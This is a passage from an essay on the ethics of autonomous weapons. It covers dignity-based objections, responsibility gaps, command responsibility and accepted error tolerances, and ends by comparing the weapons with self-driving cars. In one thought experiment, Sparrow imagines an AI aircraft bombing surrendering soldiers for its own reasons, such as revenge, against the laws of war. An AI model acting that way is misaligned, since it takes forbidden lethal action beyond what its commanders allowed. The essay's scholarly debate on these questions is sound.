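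The oddity disappears if neither mine is an agent. Jenkins and Purves explored this possibility in a chapter with the philosopher Brian Talbot. The chapter starts from the claim that robots are not really moral agents, according to *Robot Ethics 2.0*, a review of the book in The Philosophers' Magazine. Many people believe that a person may not kill one innocent bystander to save five others. Talbot, Jenkins and Purves argue that constraints like this apply only to agents, so they can't apply to a robot any more than to an avalanche. In their view, a robot should therefore do whatever has the best results, even if people shouldn't always do so. But the people who build and launch the robot are still agents, and it can be wrong for them to make one that behaves this way.

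For weapons, this means that the reasons that matter are the commander's. A commander who launches a drone because enemy tanks are about to overrun a village has as good a reason as any gunner, but one who launches it because she hates the tank crews is no better than the racist soldier. On this view, the 2015 argument was wrong to look for reasons in the weapon instead of the commander. Two of its three authors helped write the reply.

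### What people mean by dignity

Leveringhaus observes that just war theorists have mostly avoided the concept of dignity, perhaps for good reason, since people appeal to it both to defend and to oppose assisted suicide. In the debate on autonomous weapons, people use it to make several different objections, and a reply to one may not answer another.

One objection to autonomous weapons is that no human considers the person about to be killed. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argued in 2012 that no one may give a machine the authority to start using lethal force unless a human has judged, in each case, that the force is legitimate. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the UN, also held that a decision to take a life requires human deliberation. Many of us think similarly about courts. A defendant might refuse to let a computer try him, even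 if he knew it convicted fewer innocent people than juries do.

Sparrow develops this idea from *War and Massacre*, a 1972 essay by Thomas Nagel. Nagel thought that even in war, what we do to another person "should manifest an attitude to him rather than just to the situation". A soldier who shoots an enemy because that enemy is attacking him still responds to him as a person. When a machine makes the choice, no one seems to take any attitude to the victim. But Sparrow argues that unless the machine is itself an agent, it is natural to think of it as a tool with which an officer kills people, and the relationship is then between the officer and the people she kills. She doesn't know who they are, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates. Skerker and colleagues add that Nagel mainly wanted attackers to target people for something they had chosen to do,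 such as becoming combatants, and not for their ethnicity or for happening to be in the area. A sufficiently accurate machine could respect that distinction.

### Victims as data

Heyns also complained that autonomous weapons turn people into zeros and ones. Pope Leo XIV expresses a similar worry in *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), his first encyclical, or formal teaching letter. *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI*, a background paper from the US Catholic bishops (USCCB), quotes the passage. Leo writes that AI does not remove the inhumanity of conflict and can only make conflict come faster and "render it more impersonal". He also expects it to lower the threshold for using violence and to turn defence into the prediction of threats, "thus reducing victims to data". The bishops add that soldiers and leaders suffer harm too, because what they do becomes less human.

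Leo's worries about speed and the threshold for violence are predictions about how many attacks there will be. His worry about reducing people to data is a moral one, and it applies to more than autonomous weapons. The reported twenty-second checks of names from Lavender did this too, although a human approved every name. Human approval alone therefore can't satisfy someone who shares Leo's concern. People can also think this way without AI. In the Second World War, British planners measured the bombing of German cities in acres destroyed.

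A Catholic who is more hopeful about these weapons could appeal to the doctrine of double effect, which theologians trace to Aquinas. It can permit an attack that kills civilians as a side effect, if the attacker doesn't intend their deaths and the good achieved is great enough. The political philosopher Michael Walzer adds that the attacker must take due care to spare them. If a machine lets the attacker take more care, that is a reason to use it. Leo's supporters could answer that Augustine and Aquinas also cared about the state of a soldier's will when he kills, and a machine has no will. But the commander has one, so this dispute also depends on whether she or the machine does the killing.

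### No one to ask for mercy

Heyns pointed out that a person targeted by a machine can't even try to appeal to the enemy's humanity. Leveringhaus has argued that a soldier with a rifle can change his mind until he fires, and that an army that replaces him with a machine loses this chance to revise the decision to kill.

Moral judgment can go beyond the legal duty to accept surrender. During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw an enemy soldier running along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers. The man had not surrendered, and Orwell could lawfully have shot him. He didn't, partly because of the trousers, though he admitted that he was also a poor shot and had other things on his mind. An engineer could program a drone to spare men who are holding up their trousers, but that rule wouldn't capture the judgment Orwell made, which illustrates fairly well McDowell's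 point that moral judgment can't be reduced to rules.

This objection identifies a clearer loss than the others made on the victim's behalf, but it applies mainly at close range, where a human attacker would have been watching. A gun crew twenty kilometres away can't hear anyone beg for mercy. The freedom that lets a soldier spare an enemy he was supposed to shoot also lets him shoot a prisoner. Nobody knows how often either happens, but if one soldier in a hundred shows Orwell's kind of mercy and two in a hundred shoot a prisoner, replacing them all with obedient machines would prevent more deaths than it caused.

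### What soldiers have agreed to

Skerker and colleagues first ask why soldiers may kill each other. They answer that everyone has a duty to support just institutions, including foreign ones, and that the armies of reasonably just states are among these institutions. We can therefore think of opposing soldiers as having given up their right not to be attacked by each other, as long as the attacker follows the rules of war. This agreement is hypothetical and is meant to explain why a soldier killed within those rules has not been wronged.

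On their view, one can give up a right in this way only to someone who can have duties and understands the value of a human life. A machine can do neither, so enemy soldiers have not given it permission to attack them, and the commander can't pass her own permission on to it. Similarly, a client who lets her accountant see her private papers hasn't allowed him to send them to another firm, and a businessman can't hand his authority to negotiate over to his seven-year-old daughter. An ordinary gun doesn't cause this problem, because the soldier who fires it does the targeting.

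This account separates autonomous weapons from ordinary long-range ones, which is hard to do with most versions of the dignity objection. Its weak point is the assumption that the machine needs its own permission. If the machine is only the commander's tool, her permission should be enough. Skerker and colleagues also explain the rules of war partly by how those rules benefit the soldiers of both armies, and soldiers in the imagined agreement might well accept machines that killed fewer of them unnecessarily. The paper's aim is limited mainly to explaining an aversion that many people feel, and one of its three authors admits to not finding death by robot worse than death by terrorist.

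### Disrespect by convention

Sparrow doubts that the machine breaks the relationship between officer and enemy, but he argues that the officer can still disrespect her enemy by using it to kill him. Mutilating a corpse causes the dead man no pain, but it is a war crime because it expresses contempt for his humanity. What counts as mutilation depends partly on custom. Sparrow argues that, similarly, if most people feel that sending a robot to kill someone shows contempt for the value of his life, then it does. He cites a survey that found strong public hostility to such robots. He thinks this is enough to justify a treaty, though he admits that an argument from convention is much weaker than critics of these weapons might prefer.

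Leveringhaus warns that disgust is an unreliable guide to ethics. Poll respondents may also have been hostile because they feared the robots would malfunction, which has nothing to do with respect. Customs also change, and this objection would fade if people grew used to autonomous weapons. Skerker and colleagues reply that other weapons widely considered evil in themselves, such as poison gas and napalm, are cruel to their victims, and autonomous weapons need not be. The example of the corpse is a partial answer, because mutilation is wrong even though it hurts no one. But mutilating a corpse saves no one's life, and an autonomous weapon might, so a strict custom against these weapons is harder to justify.

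### Why artillery doesn't offend as much

Most soldiers who die in a large war never meet the person who killed them. Dieter Birnbacher, a German philosopher, asked in 2016 why a bomb from an autonomous aircraft should violate its victims' dignity if the same bomb from a crewed aircraft does not, since it makes no difference to the people underneath. He also warned that the concept of dignity loses its force if people stretch it to cover everything they find wrong. In *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016), Jenkins and Purves say the supposed difference in respect between autonomous weapons and widely accepted ones is illusory.

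The following comparison shows how little is unique to autonomous weapons.

| Means of killing | Does an attacker pick out this person? | Can an attacker relent on seeing him? | Does a sensor or program settle that he is a target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sniper | Yes | Yes | No |
| Artillery fired at map coordinates | No | Rarely | No |
| Anti-personnel mine | No | No | Yes, by his weight |
| Air strike on a name from a software list | Yes, but perhaps in seconds | Sometimes | It proposes him |
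| Autonomous weapon | No | Only if someone is supervising | Yes |

Artillery shares most of the faults people find in autonomous weapons, and mines share all of them. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines, though mainly because of the harm they do to civilians, so mines are not a reassuring precedent. Sparrow says the comparison may make people more uncomfortable with the older weapons. A critic can consistently say that artillery also violates dignity and that armies should not add another weapon that does, but she should then want armies to use snipers instead of howitzers wherever they can, even if some lives are lost as a result, and hardly anyone campaigns for that.

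In a 2023 article on the idea of "the human" in this debate, the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller argues that critics compare machines with a soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and isn't swayed by fear or anger. Decades of psychological research suggest that such soldiers don't exist. When a terrified nineteen-year-old sees something move and shoots a man, a human has made the decision, but hardly with the kind of deliberation that Asaro and Heyns had in mind. This doesn't refute them, because a frightened person can still stop and think, but it does mean that the dignity a human attacker offers is often only a possibility.

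The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey reached a similar conclusion in 2019. She accepts that autonomous weapons can violate human dignity in several senses, but notes that other weapons and technologies do so too, and that the word is ambiguous. She therefore advises opponents not to rely on dignity alone, and to argue also from whether the weapons can comply with the law and how they affect global stability. That seems sensible, though it means giving up hope of an objection that better technology can never weaken.

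### Ten deaths or five

In a hypothetical case, twenty enemy officers are running an unjust invasion from a headquarters in a town. The defending army can attack with a human crew that picks each target or with autonomous munitions that pick their own. The crew will probably kill ten civilians, and the munitions will probably kill five. Either attack will kill all twenty officers, and either is proportionate. The army has no safer way to attack, and it can't leave the headquarters alone without losing many more people.

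| Position | Attack it favours | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to use | Machine-run | It kills five fewer civilians |
| The killer needs the right reasons | Probably machine-run | Saving enough lives can outweigh the lack of reasons |
| A person must judge each killing | Human-run | No one may delegate the decision |
| The means expresses disrespect | Human-run | A lower death toll doesn't make the means acceptable |
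| Soldiers give permission only to people | Unsettled | The machine wrongs the officers, but perhaps not decisively |
| Dignity raises no special problem here | Machine-run | Nothing counts against the lower death toll |

In their reply to Sparrow, Jenkins and Purves suggest that sending machines is consistent with an ordinary understanding of respect if the army would be permitted to send soldiers but machines would kill fewer civilians. The passage from Leo's encyclical condemns what AI does to war, but it doesn't address whether an attack by soldiers or one by machines would be worse. A Catholic could cite the passage in favour of sending soldiers, or cite double effect in favour of sending machines.

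Sparrow argues against counting the dead in this way. An officer who deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't excuse himself by saying that other officers kill three, because civilians have a right not to be killed like this at all. Whether this applies here depends on how the five die. If the munitions mistakenly target them as officers, and the army knew that this would happen, Sparrow has a point. If the blast kills them in the house next door, their deaths are side effects, like the ten deaths the crew would cause, and his argument doesn't favour either attack. In that case, neither the crew nor the machine decides that the neighbours should die, so it is also hard to say that using the machine denies them a human decision they would otherwise have had.

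If the town has 2,000 residents and the risk is evenly spread, each has a 0.5% chance of dying in the human-run attack and a 0.25% chance in the machine-run one. If we asked them, most would presumably choose the machines. Sparrow considers a similar appeal to what civilians in Pakistan are said to prefer, and answers that consent means little when people must choose between two armed threats they did nothing to deserve. He is right that their preference doesn't entitle anyone to attack them. But here the attack will happen either way, and it would be odd to choose the deadlier one out of respect for the townspeople when they would rather we didn't.

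The preference is less decisive than it looks, because the five people the machines kill may not be among the ten the crew would have killed. One of the five may live on a street the crew would have missed, and her family could say that the machines saved other people at her expense. This complaint is serious, but ten families could make the same one if the army chose the crew.

An absolute bar on machine decisions would require the human-run attack even if it killed a thousand civilians and the machines killed five. Some moral rules may be that strict, and many people think torture is wrong no matter how many lives it would save. But torture does something terrible to a person who would otherwise have been left alone, while the officers in this case will die in either attack. An absolute bar would be justified only if having a machine, rather than a person, select them as targets were about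 as wrong as torture, and none of the arguments from dignity comes close to showing that.

It is more plausible to treat dignity as a weight. Let d be how bad it is for a machine to choose someone as a target, over and above his death, measured so that one civilian death counts as 1. If the machines choose n people, the machine-run attack is better when:

5 + (d × n) < 10, which gives d < 5/n

If only the twenty officers count as chosen targets, the machines are the better choice only when d is below 0.25. Anyone who gives dignity more weight than that must accept more than one extra civilian death for every four officers so that a person, rather than a machine, chooses the officers, who die either way. That is hard to defend to the civilians. But if the machines would kill nine civilians instead of five, they would save only one, and a d above 0.05 would be enough to favour the human crew.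 Someone could reasonably give dignity that much weight, especially since armies rarely know their expected death tolls to within one person.

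## Who answers for a wrongful killing by a machine

A court can try a soldier who murders a prisoner, but when a machine does something equally wrong, there may be no one who fairly deserves the blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004 for learning machines in general. Sparrow (2007) argued in *Killer Robots* that using autonomous weapons would be wrong because they would create such gaps. Simpson and Müller disagree with him but consider this the most important argument against the weapons.

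### The machine that bombs surrendering soldiers

Sparrow imagines an aircraft, run by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The machine knows they are surrendering and kills them for reasons of its own, perhaps to save the resources needed to guard prisoners, to frighten other soldiers, or to avenge robots that the enemy destroyed. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

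Sparrow thinks a war can be just only if somebody can bear responsibility for the deaths in it, especially the deaths of civilians. He argues that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. Responsibility also matters in practice, because nobody can prosecute war crimes without identifying the criminals. Sparrow accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons that would typically leave nobody responsible.

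The programmers are responsible if they were negligent. But if they warned the army that the machine sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the army took on the risk. And if the machine learns from experience, it may make choices that the programmers could not predict or control. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands in the wrong place. Sparrow thinks this is fair if the machine is merely unpredictable, like the shell. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence but don't determine what it does, and at some point it becomes unfair to blame her for its choices.

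The remaining candidate for blame is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that docking its wages, locking it up or destroying it would count as punishment only if the machine suffered in a way that could move us to pity, and if we would feel we had wronged it on learning later that it was innocent. A machine like that would be a person in the moral sense. Losing it in battle would be as bad as losing a soldier, so there would be little point in sending it in a soldier's place.

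Sparrow compares the machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to be fully responsible. An army could still hold the commanding officer responsible for whatever the machine does. Sparrow concludes that this would be unfair to the officer, and that holding no one responsible would be unfair to the people the machine kills.

This argument applies to fewer weapons than its title suggests. Sparrow himself says that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were like other long-range weapons that can go astray, and a drone that looks for the outline of a propane tank isn't very different. Whoever sent the drones to the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia is responsible for the deaths there. A responsibility gap would arise only if a machine made choices that were truly its own and yet could not properly be blamed for them. A post on Practical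 Ethics, an Oxford University blog, denies that autonomous weapons are agents of this kind and concludes that there are "no killer robots, just us". The argument would still matter if someone built such a machine.

### Four ways of answering for a death

People who ask who is responsible for a death may want someone to blame, someone to punish, money for the family, or an explanation. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, is mainly about legal responsibility.

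| | What it involves | What Human Rights Watch concludes about autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal liability | A court convicts and punishes someone | Usually missing, unless a person meant to commit a crime |
| Compensation | Someone pays the victims or their families | Very hard to win in court, though a government could choose to pay |
| Moral blame | Others may fairly condemn someone for what he did | A payment made without finding fault doesn't express it |
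| Duty to explain | Someone says what happened and why | States must still investigate serious violations |

The duty to compensate victims and the blame for harming them can fall on different parties. Leveringhaus gives the example of Robert Bales, an American staff sergeant who left his base in Afghanistan without permission and went on a shooting rampage. Bales got the blame and a life sentence, but the United States compensated the victims even though he had acted on his own. A state could pay a machine's victims in the same way. Human Rights Watch agrees that holding the state responsible is relatively easy, and is mostly concerned about the lack of individuals to hold responsible.

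A crime normally requires a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind. A machine can perform the act, but Human Rights Watch argues that it can't have the intention. An officer who launches the machine to kill civilians is guilty. If she launches it at what she believes are enemy troops and it unexpectedly attacks a village, she has probably committed no crime.

### Why command responsibility fits badly

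Commanders can also be guilty of crimes they did not order. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior is liable if she knew, or had reason to know, that people under her effective control were committing crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. It might seem natural to treat the machine as her subordinate, but Human Rights Watch finds four problems with this:

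- The doctrine requires a subordinate who has committed a crime, and a machine can't commit one without a guilty mind.
- The commander may not know what the machine is about to do. To have reason to know, she needs information alarming enough to call for an inquiry, and before the first atrocity there may be none.
- She can't punish a machine, and it may act too fast for her to prevent the attack.
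- She may have no effective control over it, for instance because the enemy has jammed the radio link.

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty in addition to the soldier who committed the crime. If a private shoots a prisoner and his colonel had no reason to expect it, the colonel may be innocent, but the private can still go to prison. If a machine shoots the prisoner in the same circumstances, there may be nobody to convict. Human Rights Watch worries that a machine could do this repeatedly before anyone had a legal duty to stop it.

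After the first incident, though, machines may make the knowledge requirement easier to meet. Human Rights Watch asks whether one robot's crime would put commanders on notice about every robot of the same model. It surely should, because robots of the same model run the same software and are likely to repeat the same mistake. A commander learns much less about her other soldiers when one of them shoots a prisoner.

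Part of the gap in criminal law has little to do with machines, because many fatal mistakes made by people are not crimes. People made the decisions in the American attack on the hospital in Kunduz, which killed 42. The US military disciplined sixteen of its members but prosecuted none, because its investigators concluded that nobody had meant to hit a hospital. With Sparrow's machine, even a deliberate massacre could leave nobody guilty of a crime.

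Victims' families could try suing for money instead. Human Rights Watch notes that the US military is immune from suits over combat, events in foreign countries and policy choices, which probably include the choice of weapons. A manufacturer is also immune if the government approved precise specifications, the weapon met them, and the company did not hide a danger it knew about. Even without these immunities, a family would have to prove that the weapon was defective. A civilian's death doesn't prove that, because even a lawful attack can kill civilians.

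But these obstacles also face the victims of ordinary weapons. In Human Rights Watch's own example, the Vincennes shot down an airliner, and the law stopped the victims' families from suing either the government or the manufacturer. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay them $61.8 million anyway. Governments could set up a fund that pays without proof of fault, as some have for vaccine injuries. Human Rights Watch objects, correctly, that such a fund doesn't condemn anyone or deter future killings, but it would leave the families better off than they are now.

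### Answering for the decision to send it

Leveringhaus thinks the idea of a responsibility gap lets those who deploy the weapon "off the hook far too easily". They can't know exactly what it will do, but they know it may do something unexpected, and they impose that risk on everyone in the area. Taking that risk is their decision, whether it is reasonable or reckless.

In Sparrow's example, whether the officer is to blame depends on what she knew. If tests had shown that the machine sometimes attacks people who are surrendering, and she sent it to a part of the front where the enemy was giving up, she was reckless and deserves blame. If the tests were thorough and found nothing, she may deserve none, and we should ask who designed the tests and who approved the weapon. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also looks for responsibility throughout the chain of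 command, not only in the officer who gave the order. Judging the officer by what she knew avoids part of Sparrow's complaint about unfairness, because she answers for a risk she chose to take and not for the machine's choice.

Simpson and Müller also use the comparison with child soldiers to argue against him. They accept that responsibility gaps exist. When two ten-year-old boys in England abducted and murdered the toddler James Bulger in 1993, no one was fully responsible, if we suppose that the boys' parents could not have foreseen it. But Joseph Kony and his adult lieutenants in the Lord's Resistance Army were responsible for the killings their child soldiers committed, because they had abducted the children, armed them and led them to places where unjust killings were likely. Simpson and Müller argue that an army that arms a nearly autonomous machine is likewise responsible for what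 the machine does, and that the people to blame will usually include senior officers and politicians.

Kony is easy to blame because he wanted the killings. Simpson and Müller reply that negligence is enough for blame, as when someone lets a learner drive alone. That is convincing if we know the learner isn't ready, but less so if the machine has passed every test its makers could devise. It then resembles a licensed driver, who, unlike a machine, can take the blame for his own crash.

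### Deaths within tolerance

Simpson and Müller give a separate account of responsibility for less autonomous machines, whose goals their programmers have fixed. They start with the example of a bridge. The authorities set its tolerance level, which is how reliable it has to be, including what loads and floods it must withstand. An engineer who puts too much sand in the concrete is to blame if the bridge collapses, and so is a driver who takes a seven-ton truck over a bridge with a five-ton limit. But if everyone does their job and a once-in-300-years flood destroys the bridge, perhaps nobody is to blame, because the extra money for a stronger bridge could do more good elsewhere.

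For weapons, the tolerance level would define how reliably a machine must attack only combatants. It might, for instance, permit one attack on a non-combatant for every hundred on combatants. A government that failed to set this standard would be to blame for the resulting deaths, as would engineers who built a weapon that didn't meet the standard and commanders who used a weapon outside the conditions it was built for. If none of them did anything wrong, nobody would be to blame for the deaths that still occurred.

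Simpson and Müller respond to the objection that civilians on the other side never agreed to this risk, so somebody should be to blame for every one of their deaths. They adapt an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which a danger is expected to kill 40 people in a population of 20 million. One policy halves everybody's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another leaves only 11, but makes the danger five times greater for a million people. That looks wrong, because it sacrifices a minority. A third policy removes the risk for half the population and halves it for the rest, leaving 10 expected deaths. This is unequal, but everyone is safer. Sending machines resembles the third policy if it spares an army's own soldiers and lowers the risk to the other side's civilians.

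The argument about child soldiers applies to Sparrow's machine, since a machine that kills to avenge its comrades is pursuing ends of its own. The tolerance level applies instead if the aircraft simply misses the white flags. A single bombing doesn't show that the machine is below standard, just as one patient's hallucination doesn't show that a malaria drug exceeds a limit of one hallucination per thousand patients. Investigators would have to look at the machine's whole record. If the machine met the standard, the government might owe the families compensation, but nobody would deserve blame.

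This approach is sensible for a bridge, whose regulator usually lives in the same country as the people crossing it. But the government that sets the standard for a weapon is often preparing to use it on people in another country, who don't vote in its elections, so it is tempted to make the standard too lax. Simpson and Müller also want international organisations to hold states to account. Without that oversight, their view gives a belligerent a convenient way to excuse itself.

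### What a commander controls

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, accepts for the sake of argument that responsibility requires control. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if she could give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if she gave it and wouldn't if she didn't.

Suppose a commander sends a drone to patrol a large region and attack legitimate targets, and it bombs a particular truck. She did not control whether it bombed that truck, since the same order in a similar situation might have led it to bomb another truck or nothing at all. But she did control whether people in the region faced the risk of a drone strike. Himmelreich calls this risk a probabilistic outcome and argues that her control over it can make her responsible.

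Himmelreich compares the commander to a killer whose machine kills one of two captives at random. The killer has no control over which captive dies, but he is obviously responsible. Unlike the commander, who may hope that nothing goes wrong, the killer wants someone to die. Himmelreich therefore adds the case of a mountain rescue leader who sends her rangers to save an injured climber, knowing that the attempt is dangerous, and the climber and a ranger die. She has to explain her decision, and perhaps apologise, even if it was the right one and she deserves no blame.

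Himmelreich's drone bombs surrendering soldiers because it mistakes them for legitimate targets. Any commander who sends a drone to look for targets risks a mistake like this, so she is answerable for it, much as the rescue leader is answerable for deaths in an avalanche. In Sparrow's version, the machine recognises the surrender and kills the men out of something like revenge. This is more like a ranger murdering the climber. We might ask the leader why she chose that ranger, but if she had no reason to suspect him, it would be odd to make her answer for the murder as she would for deaths in an avalanche. We would put the ranger on trial, which we can't do with a machine.

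The gap is therefore smaller than Sparrow claims, but some of it remains. The commander must still explain why she sent the machine, but if the massacre was truly unforeseeable, no one deserves to be punished for it. Such cases should become rarer as people learn how these machines fail, since a commander who has read about machines behaving strangely can't claim that all such behavior is unforeseeable.

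### Agreeing to take the blame

In 2022, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, philosophers who study the ethics of defence technology, considered whether people could close the gap by accepting responsibility in advance. In *Accepting Moral Responsibility for the Actions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, they describe this as a moral gambit. The people who design or deploy an unpredictable weapon hope that nothing will go wrong, but agree that others may hold them responsible if it does. They must also accept being held responsible as a judgment on their character, not just as a contractual obligation.

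This deals with the unfairness to the officer, because she can hardly complain afterwards if she knew what she was agreeing to and was free to refuse. In the example of the surrendering soldiers, she would be responsible for the massacre even though she could not have predicted it.

However, Taddeo and Blanchard conclude that the gambit is permissible only for non-lethal autonomous weapons, so they would not let anyone launch the aircraft in Sparrow's example on these terms. They have good reason, because the soldiers in the column could die without ever having agreed to the risk, while the officer stakes her reputation. But an artillery officer also risks other people's lives, and most of us accept this when she knows roughly how often shells go astray. An autonomous weapon with a well-measured error rate might be acceptable for the same reason. The gambit is much harder to defend when nobody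 can estimate how likely a disaster is.

It also matters who makes the promise. *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility* proposes a related arrangement for decisions to go to war, in which an actor takes responsibility for what a machine decides, and discusses oversight bodies for this purpose. An institution or a minister can refuse to approve a weapon, but a lieutenant whose superior tells her to sign a form before each launch can't easily refuse, so her signature means less.

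### The nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that when people and automated systems share control, the human operator often takes the blame, which protects the system and its makers. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

Elish's cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, where a valve stuck open although the control panel suggested it had closed. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions where they had little practice. They stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. Elish found that public accounts concentrated on the operators' errors and paid less attention to the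 design that had contributed to those errors.

A few hand-picked accidents can't show how often this happens, and official investigators in both cases also criticised design or training. But the pattern is plausible for weapons. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado trusted their software, as the Army had trained them to do. A crew like that is easy to identify and can't blame an algorithm without sounding evasive. Elish's worry therefore differs from Sparrow's, since there is somebody to blame but it may be the wrong person. An army that puts a human in the loop mainly to have someone responsible is using her as a crumple zone, unless it also gives her the time, training and authority to say no.

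### A promise to answer someone

Elke Schwarz doubts that naming the right officer would be enough. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, September 2026), she argues that the large literature on the responsibility gap has not resolved it in a way that takes moral responsibility seriously. Much of the effort goes into "responsible AI", a term people mostly use for systems that comply with the law, but lawful acts can still be unethical.

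She traces "responsibility" to Latin roots meaning "again" and "to pledge". To be responsible is to owe somebody an answer. In her view, this is a relation between people in which those who use force regard everyone it affects as human beings, not data points. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) gives a related warning that "traceability is not accountability".

An army could record everything Sparrow's aircraft detected, publish the name of the officer who launched it, and pay each dead soldier's family a fixed sum. That might be all the law requires. But if nobody would tell the families why their sons had died, Schwarz would presumably say that nobody had taken responsibility.

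The idea is attractive even though the word's Latin origin doesn't prove what responsibility is today. It's also demanding, and human armies rarely live up to it. Generals don't often write to the families of enemy soldiers their artillery has killed, even when the killing was unlawful. The argument is therefore an objection to autonomous weapons in particular only if they make this indifference worse. Schwarz also wants people to ask whether what they are doing now is likely to lead to a more violent future. Arguments for a duty to use AI weapons tend to leave out that question, because they usually begin with an attack the army has already decided to make.

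### Fewer deaths or someone to blame

Suppose that over a series of attacks, human crews would wrongly kill twenty people and machines would wrongly kill ten. Suppose also that someone would be to blame for each death the crews caused, but no one for the deaths the machines caused. An army that sent the crews for that reason would let ten more people die so that the relatives of all twenty had someone to blame.

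Sparrow's objection to counting the dead applies here too, but we also owe respect to the ten people the machines would spare. A man's family may care a great deal about who killed him, but he would presumably have preferred to live. A chance to blame someone hardly seems worth as much as the victim's life, and anyone who says it is worth half as much has conceded the argument in this case.

Courts rarely punish war crimes, so having a human to blame also matters less in practice than in theory. A court convicted only one soldier for the My Lai massacre, Lieutenant William Calley, who spent about three years under house arrest. In 2024 The New Yorker published a database of 781 possible war crimes by American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan. Military investigators had dismissed most of the allegations, but in 151 cases they found probable cause to believe there was a crime or an unjustified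 use of force. The magazine identified 572 alleged perpetrators in those cases, of whom 130 (23%) were convicted. Fewer than one in five of the 572 appear to have been sentenced to any confinement, and the median sentence was eight months. Punishment was this rare even though the United States has working courts and investigates its own troops more than many countries do.

This comparison isn't entirely fair to the critics. They can say that armies should get better at punishing their criminals, not give up on it. Even rare punishment may deter people, and blame matters to victims when no court is involved, because a family can still name a soldier who was never tried.

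The point about deterrence is more serious because it could change the number of deaths. If designers and commanders know that nothing will happen to them when a machine kills the wrong people, they may test it less and use it in worse places. A machine that wrongly killed ten people in one year's attacks might wrongly kill twenty-five in the same number of attacks five years later. An army should therefore judge a machine by its record under the rules of responsibility that will apply to its use. Simpson and Müller point out that the law could make someone liable for every failure, even where nobody is morally to blame, which would give people a strong incentive to prevent failures.

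Strict rules like this can be enforced without sending an innocent officer to prison. Navies often remove a captain from command if his ship runs aground while he is asleep. He may have done little wrong, but he accepted this condition when he took the job, and the practice encourages captains to train their crews well. A government could treat the officer who approves an autonomous weapon in the same way. It could also pay the victims without making them sue, and send someone with real authority to explain what happened.

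With rules like these, armies would rarely have to choose between saving lives and being able to hold someone responsible. After an unforeseeable massacre like the one in Sparrow's example, the victims' families would get money, an explanation and perhaps an officer's resignation, but nobody would go to prison. The lack of punishment is a real loss, though most families of people wrongly killed by human soldiers get less than these families would.

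## Why safer self-driving cars may create a duty to use them

Supporters of autonomous weapons often compare them with self-driving cars. If a self-driving car kills fewer people than human drivers do, it seems wrong to keep it off the road, and it might likewise seem wrong to reject a weapon that kills fewer of the wrong people. When philosophers began to argue about this, nobody knew whether the cars would be safer. Driverless taxis have since covered hundreds of millions of miles, which provides a good deal of evidence.

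### Human drivers as drunk robots

Robert Sparrow, who opposes autonomous weapons, and his Monash colleague Mark Howard make one of the strongest arguments for self-driving cars. In *When human beings are like drunk robots* (2017), they argue that it is unethical to sell self-driving cars until the cars are safer than human drivers, and that once they are, it should be illegal for people to drive.

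The argument for a duty to use self-driving cars starts from the idea that we may risk our own lives but have a much weaker right to risk other people's. Everyone who drives puts pedestrians and other motorists in some danger, and we accept this because people need to get around. We don't accept extra danger that serves no purpose, which is why laws against drunk driving are popular. A drunk driver makes the same trip as a sober one but is more likely to kill somebody on the way. By the same reasoning, once a car can make the trip more safely by itself, a person who chooses to drive adds danger for no good reason, as a drunk driver does.

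The argument is about cars that need no supervision. Sparrow and Howard doubt that an ordinary person can safely supervise a car that can handle the driving 99.9% of the time, because she will stop paying attention. If the car then hands over control, she will need at least two seconds, and perhaps more than thirty, to work out what is happening.

Some writers expect lawsuits to push governments towards banning human driving. A pedestrian hit by a human driver could argue that the driver was negligent to switch off the self-driving software, or that the manufacturer was negligent to fit a steering wheel. Since people keep their cars for about ten years and many enjoy driving, the first laws would probably apply only to cars that can drive themselves.

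One difficulty is that we already tolerate a lot of avoidable danger. Speed limiters, which stop cars from speeding, would save many lives, but there has been little public demand to make them compulsory. Sparrow and Howard reply that drivers see a speed limiter as a restriction and a self-driving car as an improvement, so the public will have less sympathy for people who refuse the car. They may be right about how the public will react, but that doesn't show that refusing the car is morally worse than refusing a speed limiter. It might be more consistent to conclude that we should have speed limiters too.

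### Safer than which drivers

A small share of drivers, mostly young or reckless, cause most fatal crashes. A self-driving car could therefore be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than most drivers.

Suppose a town has 100 drivers. Ten reckless ones have 60 crashes a year between them, and the other ninety have 40. The average is one crash per driver, but the careful drivers average only 0.44. If self-driving cars average 0.8 crashes a year and everyone switches to them, the total falls from 100 to 80, although the careful drivers' crash rate nearly doubles. The total falls to 48 if only the reckless drivers switch, and rises to 132 if only the careful ones do.

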